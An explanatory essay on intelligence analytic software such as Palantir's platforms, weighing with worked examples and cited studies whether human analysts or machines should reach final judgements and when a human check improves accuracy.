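# Analytic software that leaves conclusions to intelligence and defence analysts: the argument and the evidence

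## What analytic platforms do and where the analyst's judgement enters

An analytic platform is software that joins data from many sources and lets an analyst search, link, map and annotate it. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use such platforms because they hold far more intercepts, images, informants' reports and commercial records than their staff could review. The best-known supplier is Palantir Technologies, an American company founded in 2004. An early Palantir slide deck traced the product to the idea that people are better at finding patterns in information, computers are better at managing large amounts of it, and good software lets each do its own part.

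Supporters of leaving conclusions to analysts want software to gather, link and rank data, and a human analyst to make the final judgement, meaning the conclusion the analyst signs, with its stated probability and confidence. This division of work may well save time, but it is much harder to find out whether it makes the conclusions more accurate, partly because preparing data and judging it overlap.

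### The intelligence cycle and the all-source analyst

Agencies usually describe their work as a cycle. The CIA's briefing for schools, *The intelligence cycle*, lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. A policymaker asks a question, officers work out what they would need to know to answer it, and collectors gather that information. Processing makes the raw material readable; an older CIA page, *The Intelligence Cycle*, gives the examples of a translated document and a description of a satellite photograph. Analysts then work out how the information fits together, why something is happening and what may come next, and the result goes back to the policymaker.

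The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, has a slightly different list. Its *What is Intelligence?* lists direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, without a separate step for analysis. That may be only a matter of wording, but practitioners do dispute where analysis begins. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written for The Cipher Brief by a team building an AI-based intelligence service, argues that collection and analysis were rarely cleanly separated in practice, because deciding which information to credit, and how heavily, is already analysis. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, goes further and proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time.

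An all-source analyst draws on every available type of collection. ODNI counts six: intercepted signals, imagery, technical measurements of objects and events, human sources, openly available material, and geospatial information. An analyst of weapons procurement might have one intercepted call, two satellite pictures of a warehouse, an informant of doubtful reliability and several years of customs data, and must judge what they show together. *AI and expertise*, by William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, argues that decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service because it can be where they cannot. An analyst who works through a platform in turn delegates part of that job to software.

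### One question on its way through a platform

Take an invented question. Is a small trading company buying parts for a foreign missile programme?

The first step, ingestion, brings the data into one place. Palantir's deck describes imports from databases, spreadsheets, text documents and PDFs, and live connections to outside stores that the platform cannot copy. The platform turns all of this into objects (a person, a firm), properties (a name, a date of birth) and relationships (director of, shipped to), and keeps the source of each property and relationship. In the early product, a person gave structure to free text by tagging it. Language models can now do some of this work. Palantir's *Platform overview*, which covers its newer products Foundry and AIP, describes models that classify, translate and summarise documents and extract names from them before anyone opens the file. If a model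 translates "pressure sensor" as "pressure cooker", a search for sensors will miss the order. If nobody obtained the customs data of one transit port, no later step can make up for its absence.

The next step is matching, or entity resolution, which means deciding which records refer to the same person or firm. A company register lists a director called Victor Lanz, born in 1971. A visa application in another country names a V. Lanz, also born in 1971, with a different telephone number. One common method compares the records field by field, using the probability that a field agrees when both records belong to one entity and the probability that it agrees by chance when they do not. A vendor's glossary, Altss' *Entity resolution*, describes both probabilities.

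In a made-up example, surnames agree in 90% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, a ratio of 90. Birth years agree in 95% and 2%, a ratio of 47.5. Telephone numbers differ in 40% of true pairs and in nearly all false ones, a ratio of about 0.4. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 1,700, so this pattern is about 1,700 times as likely if there is one Lanz as if there are two. Software normally adds the logarithms instead, which is equivalent. The result is not decisive, because in a database of a million people about 200 strangers would share the surname and birth year by chance. The calculation also assumes that the fields agree independently, which is not true for relatives who share a name and a telephone.

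The software then compares the total with two thresholds. It links the records if the total is above the upper threshold, keeps them separate if it is below the lower one, and sends them to a person if it is in between. With an upper threshold of 1,000, the software links the two Lanz records before the analyst logs in, but with one of 2,000, a person has to review them.

A false split or a false merge can spoil the answer. *Entity resolution and deduplication*, by the graph database maker Neo4j, warns that records left split lose context, while a false merge can attach one person's statements to another. In the Lanz case, a false split could hide an earlier shipment of gyroscopes, and a false merge could make a dealer in kitchen equipment a suspect. Suppliers have tried to reduce the problem. Sayari's *Entity Resolution* describes a separate "possibly same as" stage for lower-confidence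 matches, and a Palantir patent, *Focused probabilistic entity resolution from multiple data sources* (Poh, Prasad and colleagues, 2022), sets out a probabilistic method. Palantir's *Object resolution basics* says that Gotham, the company's platform for intelligence and defence users, keeps the separate history of each merged record so that a user can undo the merge, but somebody must first suspect that the merge was wrong.

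The analyst then opens the link graph, a diagram that shows people and firms as points and their relationships as lines. Lanz directs the trading company, the trading company pays a freight forwarder, and the forwarder shares an address with a firm that supplies a military institute. A map shows where the shipments went. The analyst sets up a persistent search, a query that runs again whenever new data arrives, to flag any consignment of certain machine tools to a firm within two links of Lanz. Some products generate alerts without such a query. IBM's *Entity resolution* describes software that compares each incoming record with the entities it already holds, detects relationships and raises an alert for those of interest. Either kind of alert stops working once an adversary adapts by describing the goods differently on the customs form.

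Suppose the search returns sixty documents. The platform has to list them in some order, and an analyst with an hour to spare reads the first ten or fifteen. The sort order therefore determines which documents the analyst bases a judgement on, even though nobody would call sorting an intelligence judgement.

The analyst could also ask for a summary. In the early Palantir product, this function only collected saved states of the graph into slides. A language model can read all sixty documents and return a page, but its omissions are hard to catch. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a false sentence can be checked against its source, while missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. For example, the page on the trading company might correctly report an order for forty pressure sensors but leave out the invoice line that gives their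 grade, which is too poor for a missile.

Such omissions have been measured in fields other than intelligence. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) tested a tool that looks for gaps in machine-written summaries of hospital records. Two clinicians reviewed the gaps it proposed for 25 admissions and found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting those that at least one of them confirmed. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared machine-written disaster reports, generated from social media posts, with the reports of humanitarian organisations. On Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones, scoring 0.827 against 0.821 when graded by one particular language model. But across three disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0% of the official figures published the same day.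 Most of the missing figures were already absent from the posts, and a reader who saw only the finished report would have had no reason to suspect the loss.

At the end the analyst writes something like this: "The company is probably buying guidance components for the missile programme (about 70%). We have moderate confidence in this judgement." American analytic standards separate the likelihood that a claim is true, given here as a percentage, from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind it. The analyst chooses the wording and the number, but bases them on records, links, alerts and summaries that software selected. That selection depends on many small decisions that the analyst did not make and mostly cannot see.

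### What a filter leaves out

Suppose the platform holds 100,000 records, 20 of which bear on the trading company. A filter that finds 90% of the relevant records and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would give the analyst 18 relevant records and about 1,000 irrelevant ones.

The filter spares the analyst nearly 99% of the reading. But fewer than one in fifty of the records it returns matters, and sorting those out is tedious work in which people make mistakes of their own. The two relevant records it missed are a worse problem. They are among some 98,982 that the filter rejected, and an analyst who checked a random thousand of those would have about a 2% chance of finding either one. If one of them is the invoice with the low-grade sensors, the analyst may reach the wrong conclusion even after reasoning carefully about the other eighteen.

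A single accuracy figure for the filter does not show any of this. The filter classifies about 99.0% of the records correctly, but one that flagged nothing would score 99.98%. The useful numbers are the share of relevant records it finds (90%) and the share of flagged records that are relevant (1.8%), and improving one usually worsens the other. A looser setting might find 19 of the 20 relevant records but wrongly flag 5% of the rest, leaving the analyst with about 5,000 records to read. An engineer or a manager often chooses the setting, long before the question about the trading company comes up.

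Having a human in the loop usually means that a person must act or approve before a machine's output becomes a finding or a decision. This requirement can amount to rather little, because the person approves or rejects only the items that reach them.

### Five degrees of machine involvement

The phrase "the human decides" describes many different arrangements, so it helps to grade them by how much of the final judgement already exists when the analyst starts to think.

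| Degree | What the software produces on the trading company | What remains for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Records that match a query the analyst wrote | Choosing the query, reading, weighing, concluding |
| Flag | A new shipment or link that it picked out for attention | Deciding whether it matters, then the rest |
| Recommend | An answer, such as "probable procurement front", with a score | Accepting or rejecting the answer |
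| Draft | The text of the assessment | Checking, editing and signing |
| Conclude | A finding that goes straight to its reader | Nothing before release |

Engineers have drawn up finer scales, for which the standard reference is Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) summarises this line of work as having ten levels of automation and four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The distinction between functions gives the platform makers some support, because *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reports that automating the acquisition and analysis of information tends to bring more benefits, fewer problems and readier acceptance than automating the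 decision. This finding is about automation in general, and readier acceptance does not show that the results are more accurate.

The researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods object that such lists assume a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot* repeats their objection. The trading company example partly supports them, because an analyst who expects alerts will browse less. The scale is still useful for describing what the software hands over, but it should not be used to decide how to divide the work.

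The steps also vary more than the table suggests. Drafting can be quite harmless if the analyst has already reached a view and wants help with the prose. But if the software writes the key judgement first, the draft contains a persuasively written recommendation. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (*Studies in Intelligence*, 2026) warns that machine-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

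Older link-analysis tools belong at the bottom of the scale. In programs such as Analyst's Notebook, from the British firm i2, analysts charted people, telephones and accounts, largely from data they had selected themselves. Palantir's deck lists .anb files, the format of those charts, among those its platform can import. Gotham, as the deck and the documentation present it, retrieves and flags. A persistent search falls between retrieving and flagging, since analysts write the query but the software determines when to alert them. Palantir's newer AIP goes as far as recommending. According to the *Platform overview*, AI agents in most set-ups create "proposals" that an operator refines, accepts or turns down. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System at least flags, since it marks possible targets in imagery.

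Language-model assistants fall across the upper half of the scale. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analytic platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would flag trends, help draft key judgements and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. It is unclear whether both claims can be true, because a key judgement is the conclusion of an analyst's thinking. Ellis also said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took this to mean that no humans were involved, which would put the report at the top of the scale. Defense One's account of the same remarks does not make that claim.

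A case from the spring of 2026 closely resembles the invented question. The account rests on unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, and the Pentagon has not commented. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst with a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard report format and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake. Although a human analyst formally produced the report, the software had in effect reached the conclusion, as the scale above defines it.

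### How to score a judgement

Testing whether any of these arrangements improves analysis requires scoring the judgements. Plain accuracy is the share of judgements that match the ground truth, the independently established correct answer. That works for yes-or-no answers, but analysts state probabilities, and an estimate of 95% should earn more credit than one of 55% when the event occurs.

The Brier score deals with this. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing was true, 0 if not) and square it; the score is the average over all forecasts:

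Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so published scores are sometimes twice as large.)

Suppose an analyst gives an 80% probability that the trading company is buying missile parts and 60% that a second company is. The first turns out to be true and the second false. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and the score is their average, 0.20. A colleague who said 95% and 90% gets 0.0025 and 0.81, which average about 0.41. Both leaned the right way on the first company and the wrong way on the second, but the colleague scores worse because they were much surer of the mistake. Their score is also worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% both times.

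Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the judgements an analyst puts at 70%, about seven in ten should prove correct. Measuring it takes at least dozens of forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be fairly useless. If one in five suspect companies is buying missile parts, an analyst who gives each one a 20% probability is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose which company to inspect.

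When answers can be scored, a test of a decision-support system (software that recommends an answer a person may accept or reject) should measure the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Suppose analysts are right 70% of the time alone and 80% with the software, while the software alone is right 85% of the time. The software made the analysts more accurate, but the two together did worse than the software alone. Synergy, where the pair beats the better of the two working alone, would have required more than 85%. An agency that has ruled out machine-only conclusions on other grounds may reasonably care only about the rise from 70% to 80%, but it cannot use that rise to show that human judgement improved the result.

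Software that only retrieves or flags material has no machine-alone result, because it gives no answer to score. The nearest substitute is to give comparable analysts the same question, some with the platform and some without, and score their conclusions. Counting the documents they found, or timing how quickly they found them, doesn't measure the quality of those conclusions.

All of this depends on ground truth, which is hard to get in intelligence work. The trading company is hiding where the parts are going, and if customs officers seize the shipment because of the analyst's warning, nobody will find out for certain. Inspectors also visit the companies that analysts suspect and leave alone those they clear, so false alarms come to light far more often than misses. Even the facts about the Chinese ship are uncertain. A source called the report "entirely false", but The New Republic's *U.S.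 Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* noted that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

Poor records make the problem worse. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief complain that analysts formed much of their judgement by reflex and hardly wrote it down. They want services to preserve each judgement exactly as the analyst made it, so that no one can soften it in hindsight, and to apply Brier scoring once the outcome is known. They say this would make accuracy measurable but would not in itself make anyone more accurate, and they concede that their method has no long track record yet.

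Researchers therefore tend to work with questions whose answers will become public, such as whether a government will fall by a given date, or with invented cases. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026), for instance, tried language models on a dataset about a fictional terrorist attack. Invented cases are easy to score because the solution is known. But somebody planted that solution in the data, whereas an analyst looking at a real trading company cannot be sure that the decisive record was ever collected.

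## The argument for leaving conclusions to analysts, and the argument against

People were arguing for this division of work long before anyone could measure its results. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) drew on a log of his own working hours from 1957. He had kept it because he could find no study of how technical people spend their thinking time. About 85% of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the noise level in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer within seconds.

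Licklider therefore proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the searching, calculating and plotting. People would also handle very unlikely situations. He also gave computers a secondary role in pattern-matching and "relevance-recognizing". Present-day platforms, which rank documents by relevance, have gone well beyond that role.

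The log is weak evidence. It has one subject, who admitted that the sample was inadequate, and it measures hours, so it can show at most that a computer would save time. But Licklider also noticed that he chose problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he was intellectually capable of solving them. If the same is true of analysts, faster tools could improve their conclusions indirectly. An analyst who can trace a payment in a minute may test a hypothesis they would have skipped if the trace took a week.

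Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever, and conceded that machines alone might eventually do most of the thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He based his division of labour on what machines could do at the time, and gave no reason of principle for keeping it once they improved. He also distinguished it from "semi-automatic" systems, whose operators mainly do the jobs that engineers failed to automate. An analyst who spends the day approving alerts is more like those operators than like the human partner Licklider described.

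Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a research programme for the US Air Force. He wanted to increase people's ability to deal with complex problems, and he counted quicker or better comprehension and quicker or better solutions as gains. Grouping these together makes it easy to mistake a gain in speed for a gain in quality. He studied a trained person together with their tools, language and methods, and thought engineers should improve them all as one system. They would therefore learn rather little from testing the software by itself.

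Engelbart wanted hunches and the human "feel for a situation" to work alongside electronic aids. In his main illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer, the "clerk", does the calculations. It calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Anyone can check that by standing on the road in June, but an analyst has no such check on a platform's answer about who really controls the trading company.

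Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card applied this way of thinking to intelligence in 2005, after studying how analysts work. They described two linked loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches for material, filters it and extracts the useful parts. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst arranges those parts into a structure such as a timeline or a chart of contacts, builds a hypothesis and looks for evidence for or against it. An analyst who suspects that the trading company has a second warehouse, for example, goes back to the customs data. Pirolli and Card listed problems in both loops that technology could help with, including the effort of scanning more material and the tendency to look for confirming evidence.

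An analytic platform mostly supports the foraging loop. But analysts move back and forth between the loops, so a tool that changes what they find, and in what order, probably also changes their hypotheses.

### Palantir's version

Palantir traces its design to PayPal, the online payments company where its founders had worked. The account is a vendor's case for its own product. In MIT Technology Review's *Software That Augments Human Thinking* (2014), Shyam Sankar, then Palantir's director of forward deployed engineering, said that PayPal's automated system caught 80% of the fraud, "the dumb fraud", but missed the most sophisticated criminals. PayPal then built tools that let its staff hunt for the other 20% themselves. Sankar called the aim "human-computer symbiosis", borrowing the word "symbiosis" from Licklider.

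Ari Gesher, a Palantir engineer, made the general point in the same article that letting an algorithm work everything out from past data "works great. Except when the adversary is changing." An adaptive adversary is an opponent who changes behaviour to avoid matching the patterns a detection system has learned.

Sankar's figures support automation at least as well as they support relying on analysts, because the machine dealt with four-fifths of the fraud on its own. He did not say how much of the rest the investigators caught, or how many honest customers they suspected. PayPal also had an advantage that intelligence agencies lack. Customers who lose money complain, so the company soon learns which payments were fraudulent.

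MIT Technology Review adds the example of a 2005 online chess tournament, which two amateurs with three PCs won against grandmasters and supercomputers. Their win suggests that a good way of working with computers can make up for weaker skills. But chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so the tournament is a poor guide to intelligence and defence work, where adversaries hide information.

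Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, explains the company's division of labour by saying that people have a comparative advantage in creativity, intuition and holistic judgement. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage even if the machine is better at both their job and its own. They take the job where the machine's lead is smaller, because the machine cannot do everything at once. Software is fairly cheap to copy, which weakens this reason for leaving judgement to people.

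Lonsdale also claims that the idea of augmenting people rather than replacing them "has proven itself out hundreds of times", and he credits the software with helping to prevent dozens of attacks on the United States. He does not compare these results with those of agencies that used other tools, or with what software would have concluded alone. The magazine judged that the approach "seems to be working" based on Palantir's 1,200 employees and estimated $450 million in revenue, which show that customers wanted the product.

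### Four arguments for the analyst

The vendor's statements and the older papers contain several arguments that supporters tend to run together. Written out, they are easier to test.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Software learns patterns from past behaviour. Capable adversaries change their behaviour to escape those patterns. Analysts notice the change sooner than software does. | Where an adversary adapts, an analyst should judge. |
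| Context | Some facts that bear on the answer are not in the platform's data. Analysts know some of these facts and give them about the right weight. | An analyst should be able to overrule what the data suggest. |
| Novelty | Software needs many past cases to learn from. Some of the most important events have few. Analysts can reason about such events anyway. | An analyst should judge events without close precedent. |
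| Explanation | Readers need to question a judgement before they act on it. Analysts can give their real reasons, and software cannot. | An analyst should reach the judgement and answer for it. |

Palantir makes the argument from adaptation in an essay for about:intel, a European discussion site on intelligence. Its first two premises are that the agencies' targets are often well-resourced and determined to evade detection, and that a model does not allow for variables its makers may have left out. These are hard to dispute, since a false customs description is enough to stop the persistent search for machine tools from producing alerts. The third premise, that analysts will notice what the model misses, is much less certain. An analyst who knows that the missile programme still needs those tools may wonder why the shipments have stopped, but one who mainly reads alerts will notice nothing.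 Adversaries also design deceptions to exploit people's expectations. The argument would be weaker if, after a known change of tactics, analysts took longer than a retrained model to recover their accuracy.

The best-known example of missing context comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist whose research mostly supports the other side. A formula may predict quite reliably that a certain professor will go to the cinema this evening, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, an analyst may know that the trading company changed hands last month, although no register yet shows it. But people can see such exceptions everywhere. An agency could test the argument by recording every occasion on which analysts overruled the software because of information it lacked. If overruling it made the answer worse more often than better, the analysts' context was doing harm.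 The gap may also shrink, because analysts can enter what they know into the software. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, describes a system whose designers expect analysts to do this.

The argument from novelty goes back to Licklider, who warned that very unlikely possibilities add up to something "much too large to neglect". If fifty different upheavals each have an independent 1% chance of happening this year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Software that has learned only from ordinary years may be unprepared for all fifty. But people also learn from experience, so a shortage of past cases handicaps them too. The argument would be weakened if software earned better Brier scores than analysts on a set of questions chosen beforehand for having no close precedent.

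Palantir's essay also draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that following rules is not the same as understanding. He may be right, but the man's answers are still good, so a machine's lack of understanding is not in itself a reason to expect its answers to be wrong.

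By 2026 the builders of AI-based analysis were making a different argument. The practitioners in The Cipher Brief accept that models can produce reasoning, often fluently, but they keep judgement with people because a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft*, from the cybersecurity trade press, adds that a reviewer could always ask a human author which source supported a sentence and why the author set another explanation aside. A generated assessment can have the same headings and the same phrase about moderate confidence, but the reviewer has no author to question.

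This argument from explanation supports accountability more directly than accuracy, because an analyst can defend a wrong conclusion clearly and honestly. Its weak premise is that analysts know their real reasons. If they form much of their judgement by reflex, as the same practitioners complain, their explanations may also be partly reconstructions. An experiment could give one group of reviewers the analysts' explanations and another group a machine's conclusions with links to the sources. If the second group caught as many wrong judgements as the first, little of the argument would remain except the legal need for somebody to be responsible.

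### The case for the machine

Palantir concedes in its about:intel essay that analysts may misread data or decide badly, and that its kind of software does not solve the problem of human error. Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) treated that problem as more serious. It reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a parolee would reoffend, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

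One reason is that people are inconsistent. Suppose an analyst reads the same file on the trading company twice, some months apart, and puts the probability of guilt at 60% the first time and 80% the second. If the company is guilty, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Answering 70% both times would have scored 0.09. If the company is innocent, the average is 0.50, compared with 0.49 for answering 70% both times. Either way, the inconsistency adds 0.01 to the average squared error, which is the variance of the two answers. A fixed rule avoids this added error because it gives the same answer to the same file.

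Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that inconsistent judgement can reduce accuracy enough to matter. For each of 29 clinicians, he fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses the clinician had made from the results of a personality test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, and only applied each clinician's own habits consistently.

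None of these people were intelligence analysts. A statistical rule also needs many similar cases with known outcomes. A parole board eventually finds out who reoffended, but an intelligence agency often lacks such records. Meehl's finding therefore applies best to the repetitive parts of intelligence work, such as choosing which of thousands of shipments to inspect, and is harder to apply to a single question about a new government. This is only a limited defence of analysts' judgement, because without known outcomes analysts cannot easily learn from their mistakes either.

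Critics also point to the volume of data. One person would need about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of work, to read the 100,000 records in the earlier example at two minutes each. An agency that reserves every conclusion for its analysts therefore still has to trust some procedure for choosing which records go unread. In 2018 Weinbaum, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and Shanahan, a general responsible for defence intelligence, warned that failing to treat data as a strategic asset would give time and space away to competitors.

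SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from a Washington group that works on technology and national security, reports that doubts about whether generative AI adds anything to highly trained analysts have led many managers to ban it, limit it severely or confine it to jobs such as summarising documents. SCSP thinks this will look badly outdated once systems improve, and that AI will transform analysis. This forecast about capability does not show that machine conclusions would have been more accurate in 2024. But an agency that forbids a tool cannot find out how well it works. Allowing only summaries is not obviously safe either, because readers cannot easily notice what a summary has left out.

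In *Judgment Under tempo*, Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and easily readable products can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. This makes his claim hard to test, but if it is right, it is as much a problem for Palantir's approach as for full automation, because analysts can keep the right to sign off on every conclusion and still get worse at reaching them.

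### What recent proposals give to software and leave to people

Some practitioners want to go beyond adding AI to the existing way of working. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in *Studies in Intelligence*, former senior CIA analyst William Schlickenmaier proposes a new way of thinking about the whole craft, with six components and a series of investments and policy changes. He warns that as technology speeds up, the agencies could fail to meet their customers' demands and become obsolete before they know it. This is a reason to change how the work is organised but not yet a reason to expect better judgements, since a service can meet those demands promptly and still be wrong.

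The article on *Emergent Intelligence* assigns the work to teams of people and AI systems, which revise their conclusions as new intelligence arrives. People do the reasoning and judgement, and machines do the analysis and computing. The emphasis on continuous learning partly answers Gesher's criticism of algorithms that learn from past data. A system that is retrained every day has a better chance of keeping up with a smuggler's new vocabulary. But somebody still has to tell it which shipments were smuggled, and an opponent who knows about the retraining can feed it misleading examples.

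Martin leaves both collection and sense-making to intelligence officers, but his description of intelligence as a form of delegation can also support the case for software that draws conclusions. A policymaker who accepts an analyst's conclusion can rarely reconstruct all the reasoning behind it, and relies on the service's procedures and reputation. Supporters of machine conclusions can ask why software with a good enough record should not earn the same trust. Opponents can fairly reply that no software yet has such a record on the questions that matter most, although analysts often lack one too.

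*After the Intelligence Cycle*, in The Cipher Brief, describes the division of labour in the most detail. The software takes in raw data, sorts it by the areas of interest analysts have defined, and updates mathematical prediction models. The analysts set the scope of the questions, examine the quality and biases of the sources, and define the weights and relationships the models use. Because the system stores each choice, the team can trace a wrong judgement to a particular weight and correct it.

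The practitioners insist that they do not use AI to replace human judgement. Yet they write that, with enough stored judgements, the system could use analysts' earlier weightings to generate predictive assessments with calibrated probabilities. This is close to what Goldberg did with his clinicians. The analyst would decide how much a shipment of pressure sensors should count, and the software would calculate the 70%. Customers could also ask a chat system questions about the latest analysis at any hour, and might then read wording that no analyst had approved. The software would then produce a good part of the final judgement.

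That might be an improvement if Goldberg's result carries over to intelligence. The proposal compares its analysts to traders who revalue their positions all day, but traders learn very quickly from the market what a position is worth. An analyst of the missile programme may wait ten years to learn the truth, or never learn it. The questions that agencies still have to settle, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, include how much confidence to place in machine-generated insights and how analysts should tell those insights apart from human judgement.

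### When a final human check raises accuracy

Both sides could agree to let the software answer first and have an analyst check the result. Whether this makes the answers more accurate depends on three numbers: m, the probability that the software is right on a yes/no question; r, the share of its wrong answers that the analyst corrects; and f, the share of its right answers that the analyst overturns.

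The final answer is right in two cases. The machine may have been right and the analyst left its answer alone, which has probability m(1 − f). Or the machine may have been wrong and the analyst corrected it, which has probability (1 − m)r. Adding them gives

Joint accuracy = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)r

Subtracting m leaves (1 − m)r − mf, the mistakes corrected minus the mistakes introduced. The check helps only if this is positive, which means that

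r/f > m/(1 − m)

The right-hand side is the machine's odds of being right. A machine that is 80% accurate has odds of 4 to 1, so the analyst must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine is 95% accurate, the analyst must be more than nineteen times as likely to do so.

For an analyst who corrects 40% of wrong answers and overturns 5% of right ones (a ratio of 8), the average results over 10,000 questions would be as follows.

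| | Machine at 80% | Machine at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the check | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 800 | 200 |
| Right answers overturned | 400 | 475 |
| Right after the check | 8,400 | 9,225 |

The same analyst raises the weaker machine's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowers the stronger one's from 0.95 to 0.9225. The check stops helping once the machine's accuracy passes 8/9, or about 89%, because the machine then makes so few errors that even a modest rate of false corrections introduces more errors than the analyst fixes.

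An analyst can be useful without being more accurate than the machine. Suppose that analysts ignore the machine and answer on their own, with an accuracy of 70% whether the machine is right or wrong. Then r is 0.70, f is 0.30, and the formula gives a joint accuracy of 70%. If the machine alone is 80% accurate, this check would make the results worse. But if the same analysts overrule the machine only when they have a strong reason, r might fall to 0.40 and f to 0.05, and the pair would reach 84%, better than either alone. The benefit depends on whether analysts can tell which of the machine's answers to distrust. The arguments from adaptation, context and novelty are, in effect, three reasons to think that they can on certain kinds of question.

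The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same when the machine improves, but they probably do not. A better machine makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain may be harder to spot, which would lower r. Automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, also lowers r because wrong answers slip through. Algorithm aversion, rejecting advice that would have given better results, raises f. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and warn designers not to interfere with the way analysts gain expertise. Analysts who had only ever reviewed machine answers might be less able to correct them, although six interviews cannot show by how much.

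The formula also holds only if rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. It always does for yes/no questions, but most intelligence questions have more than two possible answers. If the analyst spots a wrong answer but picks the correct replacement only half the time, checking the answers of the machine that is right 80% of the time leaves accuracy at exactly 80%.

This calculation counts all errors equally, but an agency may not. With the machine at 95%, the analyst corrects 200 errors and introduces 475. The check would still be worth having if each corrected error mattered more than about 2.4 times as much as each new one, for instance because the corrected errors were missed missile shipments and the new ones were wasted inspections. An agency that values the argument from explanation may also accept 275 extra errors in 10,000 to have an analyst who can answer for each conclusion.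 It should at least know that it is accepting them, which requires the ground truth, because m, r and f can't be measured without it.

Finally, this calculation assumes that the analyst reviews every answer. Suppose instead that the machine at 95% marks 1,000 of the 10,000 answers as doubtful and is right on only 750 of those. If the analyst reviews only the doubtful answers, with the same r and f, they make on average 100 corrections and 37.5 new errors. Overall accuracy rises to about 95.6%, compared with 92.25% when the analyst reviews everything. PayPal divided its fraud cases in roughly this way, giving the easy ones to the machine and the hard ones to people. The method works as long as the answers marked as doubtful are the ones most likely to be wrong, and an adaptive adversary will try to look like one of the 9,000 cases that nobody checks.

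## Accountability and the rules that assign judgement to people

If software assessed suspect companies as accurately as an analyst does, and an analyst's check made its answers neither better nor worse, the arguments from adaptation, context and novelty would give no reason to involve an analyst. Many people would still want a person to make the final judgement, because somebody has to be accountable for it.

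The argument is roughly that a minister who blocks a firm's shipments or approves an attack because of an intelligence judgement owes other people an explanation. The minister therefore needs someone who will take responsibility for the judgement and face consequences if they reached it carelessly. That person must also be able to explain the judgement and answer questions not anticipated in the report, such as whether the conclusion would hold if the informant were lying. When corrected, they must be willing to withdraw the judgement and work differently next time.

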